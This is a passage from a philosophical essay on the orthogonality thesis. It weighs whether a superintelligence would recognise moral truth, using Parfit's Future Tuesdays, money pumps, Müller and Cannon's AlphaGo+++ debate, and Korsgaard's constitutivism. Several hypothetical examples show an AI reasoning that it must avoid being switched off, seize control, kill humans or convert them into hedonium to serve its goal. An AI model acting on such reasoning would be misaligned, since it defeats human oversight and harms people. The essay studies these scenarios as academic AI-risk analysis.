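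Humeans have tried to manage without such judgements. James Dreier suggests asking Maurice whether he cares how staying at home compares with the particular trip he refused. If he hadn't noticed his cycle, or doesn't care about the comparison, his preferences are irrational after all. The test concerns a choice Maurice could never face, between mountaineering and staying at home after refusing Rome. Mamou objects with the case of Mauricette, who has the same apparent cycle for a different reason. She gets homesick in Rome when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her preferences seem just as reasonable, but nothing about her suggests that she would pass the test. Mamou defends the moderate view by arguing that decision theory assumes a description that includes everything relevant to the agent, and that a separate theory should determine which descriptions are legitimate.

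Mamou's proposal works best for an agent whose concerns are known independently of its choices. If engineers build a machine to count paperclips and ignore everything else, then "a paperclip made when staples were available" is not a separate outcome for it. Its preferences could violate transitivity, and nobody could explain the violation away. When an agent's behaviour is the only evidence, it is harder to tell which outcomes it distinguishes.

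Broome's argument is therefore a problem for anyone who says that rationality never judges ends. But it only requires rationality to rule out caring about differences that don't matter, such as whether a cup of coffee was offered with one alternative or two. To rule out the goal of making paperclips, a critic would also have to claim that paperclips are not worth wanting. That claim may be true, but neither transitivity nor the emptiness problem supports it.

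### Future Tuesdays

Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays is the best-known example of a preference that seems irrational without being inconsistent. In the passage that *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes, he cares equally about every part of his future except Tuesdays. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares about that day's pains and pleasures normally. But on any other day he would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain at some other time. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays and no theory about them.

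On a Monday, his preferences satisfy all four axioms. If $x_d$ is the amount of pain he will feel on day $d$, he ranks outcomes by

$$U = -\sum_{d\,\neq\,\text{Tuesday}} x_d,$$

which is a perfectly good utility function. The post argues that if he were fully rational, he would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. It then makes a similar point about a mind ten million times smarter than von Neumann, as an objection to the orthogonality thesis. If the post is right about the man, reason requires something that von Neumann's axioms leave out.

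Sharon Street, a philosopher who thinks that what matters to an agent depends on its own attitudes, disputes the verdict on the man himself. Her 2009 paper defends Future-Tuesday Indifference, and its subtitle refers to "ideally coherent eccentrics". According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post criticising the paper, Street distinguishes two ways of filling in the story's details.

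In one version, the man's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's passage. His Monday self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if a different person took over his body once a week. In the other version, he is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays even while he feels it. Street calls this character Indy and suggests that he resembles a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from the pain of hot coals. Indy feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so his willingness to have it on a Tuesday looks less strange.

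The blog post replies that Indy is then just avoiding suffering, like anyone else. It proposes a stricter case in which Indy must choose between intense suffering on a Tuesday and moderate suffering on the real Wednesday. A machine would ensure that he fully experiences the Tuesday suffering, if necessary by making him believe that it is Wednesday. If he picks the moderate suffering, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he picks the intense suffering, he seems as irrational as Parfit's man did at first.

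This is a good objection to Street's use of Indy, but it relies on the reader's sense that the second choice is crazy. The post doesn't derive a contradiction from that choice, and the utility function above shows that there isn't one in the man's preferences on a Monday. The choice also seems crazy largely because he cares about pain on six days and makes an arbitrary exception for the seventh. A machine that cares about every paperclip equally makes no such exception, so its goal would be permissible even if reason forbids arbitrary exceptions.

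The man whose preferences change at midnight has a different problem, because a trader can exploit him. Suppose he is due to have a mild pain on Wednesday. On Monday he pays 1 dollar to replace it with agony on Tuesday evening. By Tuesday morning he cares about Tuesday, and he pays 5 dollars to reverse the swap. He will have the same mild pain on Wednesday as before, but he has lost 6 dollars.

He could avoid this loss by having the same attitude all week, but several attitudes would do:

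| His attitude | Pays $1 on Monday? | Pays $5 on Tuesday? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores Tuesday's pain until Tuesday | Yes | Yes | Mild pain, $6 poorer |
| Always cares about every day equally | No | – | Mild pain, nothing paid |
| Never cares about pain on Tuesdays | Yes | No | Agony, $1 poorer |
| Only ever cares about pain on Tuesdays | No | – | Mild pain, nothing paid |

The man who never cares about Tuesdays has a terrible evening, but he gets what he paid for and wouldn't pay to undo it. The threat of exploitation gives Parfit's man a reason to make his preferences stable, but he can do that equally well by always caring about Tuesdays or by never caring about them.

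He may not need stable preferences if he can plan ahead. On Monday he could foresee that he will reverse the swap, and so keep his dollar. Or he could pay someone to make the swap irreversible, as Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so he could not give in to the sirens. He would then avoid the 6-dollar loss but suffer agony he would gladly have paid to escape. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a similar disagreement about Ulysses, who chose wisely given what he knew about his future self, but did worse than a man who could have sailed past freely and gone home.

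### Whether agents must avoid exploitation

Losing money through a change of mind is not always irrational. Someone who buys a piano, loses interest and sells it for half the price ends up with less money and no piano, but may have made no mistake at either time. Gustafsson's money pumps avoid this complication because his agents keep the same preferences throughout. The case against Parfit's man, who can predict his change of mind every week, is stronger than the case against the piano buyer, but it still assumes that his preferences on Monday and Tuesday ought to agree.

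*Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) reports that the philosopher Isaac Levi considers arguments from exploitation valid only when all the choices happen at one time. The paper disputes his position. If he is right, the case against Parfit's man fails, and so does the usual case against the coffee drinker, whose trades happen one after another.

Edward McClennen and other defenders of "resolute choice" think that an agent can make a plan and stick to it, even when it later prefers something else. A resolute coffee drinker would decide at the start to refuse every offer and would keep his cup without paying anything. But it is hard to say what it means to prefer one option, be free to take it, and choose another. If the drinker cares about keeping to his plans, that concern should already be part of his preferences. Gustafsson assumes that only the options still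 open to an agent should affect its choice, and a resolute agent violates that assumption.

Completeness is especially open to doubt. Suppose an agent can't compare an apple with an orange, or the orange with a slightly bruised apple. It might swap the apple for the orange and then the orange for the bruised apple, ending up worse off by its own standards. But it could also keep the orange, so it isn't forced into the loss. To show that the agent is irrational, Gustafsson needs the further principle that an irrational series of choices must contain at least one irrational choice. *On Money-Pump Arguments*, a blog post by a reader unconvinced by Gustafsson's book, adds that the money-pump arguments for transitivity and independence already assume complete preferences. Whether rationality requires completeness has some practical importance, because some proposals for building AI systems that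 people can reliably shut down depend on giving the systems incomplete preferences.

These criticisms don't help an opponent of the neutrality premise. If rationality doesn't require one of the axioms, more agents count as rational, and every agent that satisfied the full list still counts. The paperclip machine satisfies all four axioms if it ranks a finite set of outcomes by the number of paperclips, so it counts as rational whether or not an axiom is dropped. The researcher Jessica Taylor argues that agents become more coherent as they become more intelligent. If so, cyclic preferences should be rarer among very capable machines, but a consistent desire for paperclips would persist as easily as a consistent desire for human welfare.

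## The objection that a superintelligence would recognise and follow moral truth

A desire for nothing but paperclips may be consistent, but many people doubt that a machine could understand the rest of the world and still not see that paperclips aren't worth killing for. Dung illustrates this doubt with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported the Nazis. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception. Most outstanding researchers left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler, so perhaps the intelligence that made them good scientists also helped them see what was wrong with Nazism. But this history is weak evidence about machines, because many of those scientists were Jewish and had to flee, and all of them began with human sympathies that a paperclip machine might lack.

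### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon think that both premises of the standard argument for extinction risk are true, but only if "intelligence" changes its meaning between them. The premise about losing control concerns general intelligence, the broad kind that people have and a superintelligence would have more of. The premise about goals concerns only instrumental intelligence, or skill in choosing means. An argument that switches meanings like this is invalid. (Every bank lends money, and the Thames has two banks, but it doesn't follow that the Thames has two lenders.)

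Müller and Cannon then try to repair the argument by using one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, they find the premise about goals hard to believe. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could think about that goal and give it up. A defender of the premise would have to say that a superintelligence could not or would not reflect on its goals, would never revise them after reflecting, or would not act on the revised goals. But people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and a superintelligence is supposed to be more capable than people.

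If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the premise about losing control is hard to defend. AlphaGo and AlphaZero, two game-playing programs, are far better at Go than any human but aren't a threat to anyone. A chess program has no information about what the pieces look like. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game, as in a scenario by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, in which a chess computer realises that it would play better with more computing power and a secure electricity supply. Müller and Cannon regard this ability to step outside a task as a mark of general intelligence. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep working out which battles matter and may decide to lose one to win the war.

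Their main illustration is an imaginary system called AlphaGo+++, a hugely improved AlphaGo that still has the goal of winning at Go. As they understand the extinction argument, it requires such a system to have some thoughts but not others. Here are some of their examples, reworded:

| Thoughts the system can have | Thoughts it cannot have |
|---|---|
| I could win by robbing a bank and bribing my opponent. | It is more honourable to win by playing better than by bribery. |
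| I can't win if someone turns me off. | I am responsible for what I do. |
| The more I control the world, the better my chances. | Controlling the world could make people suffer and violate their rights. |
| I should kill all humans, because then I'd be likelier to win. | Stabbing people hurts them, so other things being equal I should avoid it. |

The full list of inaccessible thoughts has ten items, including that some things matter more than winning at Go and that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can see the relevance of bribery would not also see the relevance of reflecting on its goals. The division between accessible and inaccessible thoughts seems arbitrary to them.

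### What the Go machine could conclude

Häggström replies by distinguishing two senses of "accessible". A thought is weakly accessible if the machine can consider whether it is true, and strongly accessible if the machine can also conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider anything that people can, so every thought on the list is weakly accessible. But intelligence can make a conclusion harder to reach. Häggström's example is the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. An intelligent machine can consider this claim but will not believe it, because it is false.

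He thinks some of the moral claims on the list may also be false when the Go machine applies them to itself. One is that killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal. The machine's utility is the number of games it wins, and "everything else being equal" means that this number stays the same, so killing everyone has zero utility.

This is convincing for "utility", a technical term that refers to a particular agent's goals, but less so for "honourable" or "responsible". A machine that took "stabbing people is wrong" to mean "stabbing people loses games of Go" would have misunderstood the sentence. An easier reply for the defender is to accept that the machine could have all the thoughts in the right-hand column. Some of them are facts about people, such as that stabbing hurts, which the machine would need to predict what people will do. The defender can also accept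 that the machine could know bribery is dishonourable, provided that this knowledge didn't change its final goal.

The line between means and ends is also less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. The machine can decide whether to get more electricity by testing whether it would lead to more wins. If it applies the same test to winning itself, the answer is trivially yes, and it will reach a different answer only by using some other test that it cares about. Müller and Cannon mention an adult who lets a child win at chess because the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it. The adult can set winning aside because they already wanted that enjoyment, whereas a machine with a single final goal has no other goal to appeal to.

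Häggström considers four replies a defender might make about reflection. He rejects the reply that a superintelligence could not reflect on its goals, because people can reflect on theirs. He also rejects the reply that it would not act on a revised goal, because he defines an AI's goal as whatever the AI acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect, which may depend on its design. But he expects it to revise a final goal rarely or never, outside some special situations such as blackmail, because it would judge any change by the goal it already had.

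He attributes people's greater flexibility partly to confusion about what they want, and suggests that a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin is among the closest human equivalents to a single-minded machine. The comparison is awkward for his case, since addicts often wish they didn't want the drug, and some give it up. Dung suggests instead that people's final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which nobody revises. That makes people look more like the machine, but only by leaving out friendship, religion and many other things that people value for their own sake and sometimes abandon.

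Häggström says he would struggle to name any part of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal, so he counts all intelligence as instrumental. On that view, both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals across a very wide range of situations, which would answer the charge that the argument switches meanings. The premise about control may need even less. Dung points out that an AI might overpower humanity without being a superintelligence, by being better than people in a few strategically important areas. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly. Their objection would remove the danger of extinction only if a machine that had learned to step outside its task would also change its final goal, and their main evidence that it would is what people do.

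Müller and Cannon consider defending the argument by saying that no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover by reflecting. They reply that the defender could then call extinction a risk only "in my ethics" and could not discuss it with anyone who disagreed. Häggström calls this a straw man, since he is very sceptical of moral realism and still argues about ethics almost every day. In any case, whether it is true that people could die doesn't depend on any theory of why their deaths would be bad.

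### Whether moral learning comes with general learning

Müller and Cannon don't explain how broad intelligence would lead to better goals. Railton (2020) suggests how it might in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*. There may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If so, nobody could easily remove a system's ethics without damaging the rest of its mind. If engineers instead added ethics to a finished intelligent system as a separate part, someone could remove that part and leave the intelligence intact.

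Some of Railton's evidence comes from psychopaths. Contrary to their popular image, research finds that they have serious problems with attention and impulse control, and are bad at foreseeing harmful outcomes, even for themselves. Other evidence comes from infants, who have to understand the people around them to get their needs met. By nine months they can work out people's goals from their actions, and they gradually build a picture of social life that isn't centred on themselves. At three or four, children will question an authority's rule if they think it does undue harm or is unfair.

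Railton also argues that knowledge is a shared project. A manipulative person can do well by exploiting a community of inquirers, but this doesn't mean manipulative people could build and sustain one. People who score high on tests of Machiavellian personality are more likely to play trust games in the way economists call rational, but there is no known human community where most people play that way. Self-driving cars would likewise learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own data to gain an advantage over the others.

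Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning, so a superintelligence could excel at ethics without caring about it. Railton's suggestion mainly threatens the tendency version of the neutrality premise, because it implies that most systems that became highly intelligent would acquire good values in the process.

The distinction between understanding and caring does not fully answer Railton, because he uses "ethical sensitivity" to mean a capacity to respond appropriately as well as to detect what matters. But his evidence mostly concerns understanding and the benefits of cooperation. The infants, for example, are learning to model other people accurately. Railton says that an artificial system could also give other people's goals "intrinsic weight" when it compares possible actions. In the earlier example with the clip machine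 and the welfare machine, a machine with an accurate model can fill in the column for happy people correctly even if $w$, the weight that determines how much that column counts, is zero.

The evidence about cooperation shows that agents who need each other do better by being trustworthy. A machine that cooperated for this reason might stop when it no longer needed anyone. A thousand copies of the paperclip machine could also pool their data without any ethics, since they would all have the same goal. Railton's suggestion is strongest for systems that learn roughly as children do, among others whose cooperation they need, and it applies less to a machine that has outgrown that need.

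Today's chatbots show some moral understanding. Thorstad asked one to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Thorstad takes this as a reason not to assume that a superintelligence would have a primitive understanding of morality. But the answer doesn't show what the system would do if it could carry out the plan.

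In *Meta-ethics and AI*, Lu (2026) argues that for an AI to have an ethics of its own, it must have moral reasoning, the intention to do what is right, and the ability to reflect on its moral framework and revise it. Lu denies that current language models have even moral reasoning, since they do not work out for themselves which principles they should follow. The machine Dung describes would have moral reasoning but would not intend to do what is right.

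### The argument from moral truth

Dung's machine would be impossible if no sufficiently intelligent agent could know what is right without doing it. Häggström works out what would have to be true for this hope to succeed, and finds three claims:

- *Moral realism*: there are objective moral truths.
- *Knowability*: any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn which moral claims are true.
- *Strong moral internalism*: any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what morality requires acts accordingly.

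Häggström calls the combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He calls the second claim moral cognitivism, though philosophers more often use that term for the view that moral judgements express beliefs. He accepts that if the Tall Order is true, most of his reasoning about the Go machine and the paperclip machine fails. He also admits that the reasoning is slightly circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of any kind, which the Tall Order would rule out.

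The objection needs all three claims. Suppose, as Häggström does, that the true morality consists of the Ten Commandments. If moral realism is false, the Commandments are one code among many, and the Go machine can work out that killing everyone would break them but do it anyway, because its goal concerns Go. If the Commandments are true but the machine cannot find this out, it may never consider them binding, or it may settle on some other code. If it learns that they are true but this knowledge doesn't motivate it, it can still kill people while accepting that killing is wrong.

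The third claim is stronger than what philosophers usually call moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right necessarily brings some motivation or reason to do it. Some motivation may not be enough to produce the act, because, as Bostrom points out, a stronger desire could override it.

The objection also assumes that a superintelligence could know the moral truth, which is open to question. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, discuss arguments that natural selection shaped human values without regard to whether they were true. They adapt a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If evolution gave people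 their moral beliefs in a similar way, those beliefs are a poor guide to moral truth, and an AI that learned ethics from human writing could inherit the problem. Dale and Saad stress that these arguments are extremely controversial, but point out that an AI might drastically change its values in response to one even if the argument is unsound.

### The case for the Tall Order

The simplest case for thinking that a superintelligence would be moral appears in a forum post called *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*. It goes roughly like this:

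1. There are true facts about morality.
2. More intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs.
3. They therefore tend to have more true moral beliefs.
4. Believing that something is wrong is a strong reason and motive not to do it.
5. Superintelligent agents will therefore probably have final goals that fit their moral beliefs, which will probably be true.
6. So superintelligent agents will probably be moral.

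The argument is about tendencies, and its author concedes that it doesn't refute the claim that a brilliant paperclip machine is possible. One commenter objects that even if intelligence makes true moral beliefs more likely, and such beliefs push an agent towards acting well, both effects might be weak. An AI just intelligent enough to disempower humanity could still be far below the level of intelligence at which these effects would make it safe.

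The essay that used Parfit's case of Future Tuesdays against the orthogonality thesis does more to defend the second and third steps. It argues that an AI able to take over the world would have to know calculus, and would know that there cannot be a married bachelor. If it can discover truths like these, which aren't facts about the physical world, it should be able to discover moral truths as well. The essay compares this to human reasoning, which evolved because it helped people reproduce, but which people have also used to recognise that some of their instincts are misleading. It also argues that being able to imagine a brilliant paperclip machine doesn't show that a superintelligence would be like that, since we can just as easily imagine a being that reasons superbly about everything except evolution, and we don't expect a superintelligence to deny evolution.

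The comparison with creationism works if the machine's mistake is a false belief. A superintelligence would presumably find out that evolution happened, and perhaps also that happiness is good and paperclips are not. But while accepting the evidence for evolution is enough to stop someone being a creationist, a machine persuaded that paperclips are worthless might go on making them. The essay answers that a fully rational agent would pursue what it knew to be worth pursuing, just as a fully rational man would care about his pain on Tuesdays. This answer assumes that rationality involves more than skill in choosing means, and anyone who doubts that a superintelligence must be rational in this sense will doubt the conclusion.

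The essay also suggests that a machine that isn't conscious, and so doesn't know what pleasure is like, might try to become conscious, just as people would want to try an unfamiliar experience if many aliens assured them that it was objectively good. This argument faces a similar difficulty, because people would want to try the experience only because they already hope for good experiences. A paperclip machine wouldn't be curious in this way unless it already cared about what was good.

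The author is cautious about the result, giving moral realism about an 85% chance of being true and the orthogonality thesis nearly 50%, and remains very worried about AI.

*Against Coercion* (2026) concludes that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, the AI will adopt objective moral values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also observes that moral laws differ from physical ones because moral agents can break them. People who know they should keep a promise sometimes don't, and a machine might do the same. The conclusion follows if being a "genuine moral agent" includes being willing to obey moral laws, but then the paperclip machine is not a genuine moral agent.

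### How many philosophers accept the premises

Realism and internalism are both respectable views among specialists. Dung reports figures from the 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers for those who work on metaethics, the study of what morality is and how anyone could know about it:

| Question | Accept or lean towards |
|---|---|
| Moral realism | 65.35% |
| Moral anti-realism | 25.88% |
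| Moral internalism | 41.18% |
| Moral externalism (moral judgements need not motivate) | 44.80% |

The Tall Order needs both realism and internalism, and the share of metaethicists who accept both cannot be calculated from these figures. If the same people answered both questions, the overlap is between $65.35 + 41.18 - 100 = 6.53\%$ and 41.18%. If the two views were unrelated, the overlap would be about 27%. Dung notes that realists seem especially likely to be externalists, which suggests it is lower than that.

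Philosophers in general are also closely divided on moral motivation. PhilPapers' *Moral motivation* (2020) reports that 41.01% of 1,429 respondents accepted or leaned towards internalism and 39.33% externalism, while 11.69% were undecided. In departments comparable to those in the 2009 survey, internalism fell from 34.91% to 29.63% and externalism rose from 29.75% to 33.18%, making externalism the more common of the two views.

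Even these figures probably overstate support for what the Tall Order requires, because the survey did not ask which kind of internalism people had in mind. Dung points out that many internalists hold only a conditional view, on which moral judgements motivate people if they meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence might not meet that condition. Many internalists also think that other desires can override the moral motive.

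### What internalism rules out

To make the task harder, Dung assumes an unconditional form of internalism, on which anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. Dung thinks it still does not follow that a superintelligence that knows the moral truth will be motivated to act on it, because internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction about what moral judgements cause.

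Dung's argument relies on amoralists, people who understand moral theory very well, and perhaps even teach it, but feel no motivation to behave morally. Psychopaths may be real examples. Internalists usually accept that such people can exist, but deny that an amoralist who says "I ought to help" is sincerely making a moral judgement. The amoralist may be using "ought" only to report what other people call right, or may not have fully grasped the concept. If a machine says that killing is wrong and then kills everyone, internalism implies only that it wasn't making a genuine moral judgement, which Dung says is "not comforting".

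A comparison with promises supports Dung's view. If everyone agreed that a promise is genuine only when the speaker intends to keep it, no genuine promise would be made in bad faith. But lending money would be no safer, because swindlers would still say the same words. Similarly, defining moral judgement in a particular way can't make a machine kinder.

An opponent could answer that a superintelligence by definition surpasses people in virtually every domain. If amoralists fail to grasp a concept, that looks like an intellectual failing, which a superintelligence shouldn't have. Dung responds that the amoralist's failing has nothing to do with intelligence, because the amoralist lacks the motivation itself. If the opponent insists on that definition, the paperclip machine isn't a superintelligence, but it could still equal one in engineering, strategy and persuasion, the abilities that would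 let it kill people.

Dung's reply, however, protects the neutrality premise only as a claim about skill in prediction and planning, though that skill matters most for whether the machine could overpower people. If moral realism and unconditional internalism are both true, the amoral machine does not know a truth, and ideal knowledge would give it at least some motive not to kill. The stability version would then be false for a machine that cared only about paperclips.

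Internalism could reassure anyone only if it were recast as a causal claim, for example that any mind that fully understood what agony is like would want to prevent it. Amoralists would then be evidence against the claim, unless they all lacked that understanding. Railton's evidence gives some support to the idea that psychopaths lack it, since they misjudge their own future suffering as well as other people's. But establishing the claim for every possible mind, including minds that cannot suffer, would take far more evidence.

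Häggström concludes that because nobody knows whether the Tall Order is true, a sensible person should give it a probability between zero and one. This lowers the estimated risk of extinction but does not eliminate it. Suppose the risk is 20% if the Tall Order is false and zero if it is true. Someone who thinks the Tall Order has a 30% chance of being true should put the risk at $0.7 \times 20\% = 14\%$. Häggström also mentions intermediate possibilities, in which reflection leads AIs to one of several final goals instead of a single moral one.

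### Whether moral truth would spare people

The calculation assumes that a machine that followed moral truth would let people live. Realism, knowability and internalism don't guarantee this, because none of them specifies what the moral truth is. If it includes a strict rule against killing, people would be safe from a machine that obeyed it, but other moral theories give less assurance of safety.

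Häggström discusses an example from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, which tells everyone to maximise pleasure minus suffering. A superintelligence that followed it would have strong reasons to turn as much matter as it could into "hedonium", Bostrom's name for matter arranged to produce the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are very far from that arrangement, so the machine would convert their matter into hedonium too. If the Tall Order is also true, building a superintelligence would doom humanity because the machine would act on this morality.

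Müller and Cannon think a superintelligence might conclude that human extinction, perhaps without harm to anyone, was ethically best, and they doubt that "risk" would be the right word in such a case. Dung says that if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it. These replies concern whether people should object to extinction. They do not make it less likely, so someone who wants to know whether their grandchildren will survive still has reason to worry. People might also be unable to tell a machine that had found the moral truth from one that had made a terrible mistake, since either might announce that everyone had to die.

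Bostrom proposes a compromise in case hedonistic utilitarianism is true but designers can still choose a superintelligence's values. They could let it turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but keep the Milky Way for people and animals. With a hundred billion other galaxies available, this would give up only about one part in a hundred billion of the possible pleasure. The compromise works only if the Tall Order is false. A machine that had to do what hedonistic utilitarianism requires would convert the Milky Way too, because the hedonium it could make there would contain far more pleasure than the people living in it.

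## The view that acting for reasons already commits an agent to certain ends

The hope that a superintelligence would follow moral truth depends on there being moral facts for it to find and care about. Constitutivists try to ground morality's authority in norms that they think bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act, much as moving bishops diagonally is part of playing chess. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, credits the view's recent popularity mostly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. If such norms had enough content, the paperclip machine could not make a plan without committing itself to an end other than making paperclips.

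The most ambitious versions of this view follow Immanuel Kant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics*, Kantians hold that reasons to be moral come from our nature as rational agents rather than from our interests or desires, and so apply to every rational being.

### Korsgaard on taking the means

Most people who doubt that reason can judge final goals still accept one rule of practical reason, which is to take the means to your ends. Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a paper that first appeared in 1997, argues that nobody can stop there, because the rule binds an agent only if reason also requires some ends. Pieced together from this paper and her later ones, the argument goes roughly like this:

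1. A rule guides an agent only if the agent could break it.
2. Suppose an agent's end is whatever it wants most, and what it does settles what it wants most. Then it cannot break the rule, because whenever it seems to neglect an end, it must have wanted something else more.
3. Having an end must therefore be more than wanting something. The agent has to will the end, which means setting itself to bring the end about.
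4. If the agent has no reason to will the end, it has no reason to take the means either.
5. So the rule about means gives reasons only together with some principle that gives reasons for ends.

Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates the worry behind the first two steps with the king in *The Little Prince*. The king boasts that even the sun obeys him, but he waits until evening to command a sunset, so he has no authority even though nobody ever disobeys him.

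Korsgaard also distinguishes breaking the rule from making a mistake. In *The Myth of Egoism* (Korsgaard, 1999), a woman adds vermouth and olives to a glass of white vinegar that she thinks is vodka. She has a false belief, but nothing is wrong with her will. Someone who has decided to get healthy and knows that this takes exercise is irrational if they stay on the sofa, even though they have no false belief. Someone who would merely like to be healthy can stay on the sofa without breaking any rule.

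Hubin replies that the second step works only against Humeans who define preferences by choices. If a desire is a psychological state for which behaviour is just evidence, people can fail to do what they most want, and so can break the rule. He also rejects the complaint that a Humean can explain how reasons pass from ends to means but not where those reasons come from, because he thinks it misunderstands the theory's purpose.

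In *Normativity, Commitment, and Instrumental Reason*, Wallace (2001) agrees with Korsgaard that choosing is more than having beliefs and desires, but denies that choosing an end means endorsing it. For instance, people show great skill at procrastinating while believing they should be working. Wallace calls this skill "cleverness". He thinks it is a real form of instrumental rationality that Korsgaard's account has trouble explaining.

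Even if the whole argument works, it does not show which ends an agent has reason to pursue. A machine that considered paperclips supremely worth making would have a reason to offer, though perhaps a bad one. Korsgaard needs a further argument about what every agent must value in order to rule that reason out.

### From having ends to valuing people

Christine Korsgaard argues for this view in her lectures *The Sources of Normativity*. People can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. They answer by drawing on what Korsgaard calls practical identities, the descriptions under which they value themselves, such as parent, teacher or citizen. Anyone can lose or give up a particular identity, but a reflective being needs some identity to have any reasons to act. That need comes from what Kantians call our humanity, the capacity to set ends and act for reasons. Korsgaard concludes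 that whoever values anything must also value their own humanity, because their other values depend on it.

*Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics* describes a related "regress argument", which starts from the claim that all agents represent their ends as objectively good. Suppose someone wants to learn the cello. Playing the cello is good only if somebody cares about it, so its goodness seems to come from someone's rational choice. According to the argument, a person who treats their own choices as making things good must treat the chooser as valuable too.

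Korsgaard extends this to other people by arguing that reasons are public. She thinks nobody can have reasons that in principle count only for them, just as nobody can have a language that only they could understand. On her view, if my humanity gives me a reason to object when you hurt me, you have to recognise that reason, and I have to recognise yours.

Both moves are open to doubt. An agent might confer value on things without having any itself, just as a rubber stamp can make a letter urgent without being urgent. Langton (2007) examines Korsgaard's account of value partly to determine whether and how a person called Maria has value "in herself". The claim that reasons are public also seems to rest on a confusion between understanding a reason and sharing it. A chess player can understand why her opponent wants to take her queen without having any reason to help.

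*Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism* (Samuel 2023) instead explores the view that agency is itself social and involves agents recognising one another. If that is right, a machine that treated everyone as an obstacle might not be an agent. It would still need to predict what people do, but that requires much less than recognising them.

Korsgaard has another argument for morality, based on Kant's idea of universal law. In *How We Can Be Free* (Korsgaard, 2024), she argues that to act is to be the cause of something, so an agent must take effective means, or it causes nothing. It must also act on a principle it has chosen for itself, or the effects are not its own. She adds that Kant still had to show that a principle an agent chooses for itself must be one it would choose for anyone in its circumstances.

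Suppose Kant can show this. His standard example of a principle that fails the test is making false promises to get loans, because if everyone did it, nobody would lend. But the machine can want everyone to follow the principle "any agent that can make more paperclips should do so", and would get more paperclips if they did. Critics call this kind of problem "empty formalism", which *The End of Agency and the Origin of Morality* (2025) lists as the main charge against Kantian constitutivism.

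Korsgaard distinguishes this bare test from the moral law, which allows only principles that all rational beings could act on together in a workable cooperative system. A principle of turning people into paperclips would presumably fail that stricter test. But the machine has a reason to apply the moral law only if it must treat other agents' reasons as its own, which again depends on reasons being public.

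### What the paperclip machine could refuse

A machine whose goal is to make paperclips has to take the means to that end. If it knew that it needed wire and never got any, it would make no paperclips. But it does not have to think of taking the means to its end as a binding rule. It could store a description of its goal, compare its actions with that description and repair any part of itself that worked against the goal. It could then break the rule, notice and correct itself without judging that paperclips are worth making. Korsgaard would say that this explains the repair without giving the machine a reason for it, but the machine would still make more paperclips after the repair.

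The machine's planning also doesn't depend on having a reason for its end. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's account of the rule, points out that how to achieve something is a theoretical question, about what is the case. Yudkowsky's construction of a paperclip machine relies on the same fact. A machine built to stop if it looked for a justification of its goal and found none would just stop, which is safe for people but isn't the same as valuing them.

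Korsgaard argues in *The Myth of Egoism* that the rule about means does not require anyone to satisfy as many of their desires as possible. A man with gout who wants both a rich meal and good health needs a further principle to choose between them, and that principle already includes a view about what is good for him. The paperclip machine is a maximiser, but it avoids this difficulty because its only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible, so it needs no further principle to rank its desires.

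The paperclip machine could also refuse to value its own agency, which Korsgaard thinks every agent must value. Suppose it can make 1,000 paperclips by running its factory until the wire is gone, or 1,200 by also melting itself down at the end. A machine that valued its agency as an end in itself might refuse the second plan, but the paperclip machine will choose it for the extra 200 paperclips. In most situations it would protect itself, but only because it can usually make more paperclips if it keeps working.

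The machine has even less need to value people's agency, since it can predict people without giving any weight to what they want. The only norm it would be worse off for rejecting is the one about means, and that norm does not concern people.

### Self-understanding and the consistent Caligula

Velleman proposes a less obviously moral aim for action. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he describes someone walking up Fifth Avenue who suddenly realises that he doesn't know what he is doing there. He stops until he remembers why he is there or thinks of something else to do. Velleman thinks he stops because agents want to understand what they are doing, and they manage this largely by doing what would make sense to them. On his account, a reason for an action is something that would make the action intelligible to the agent.

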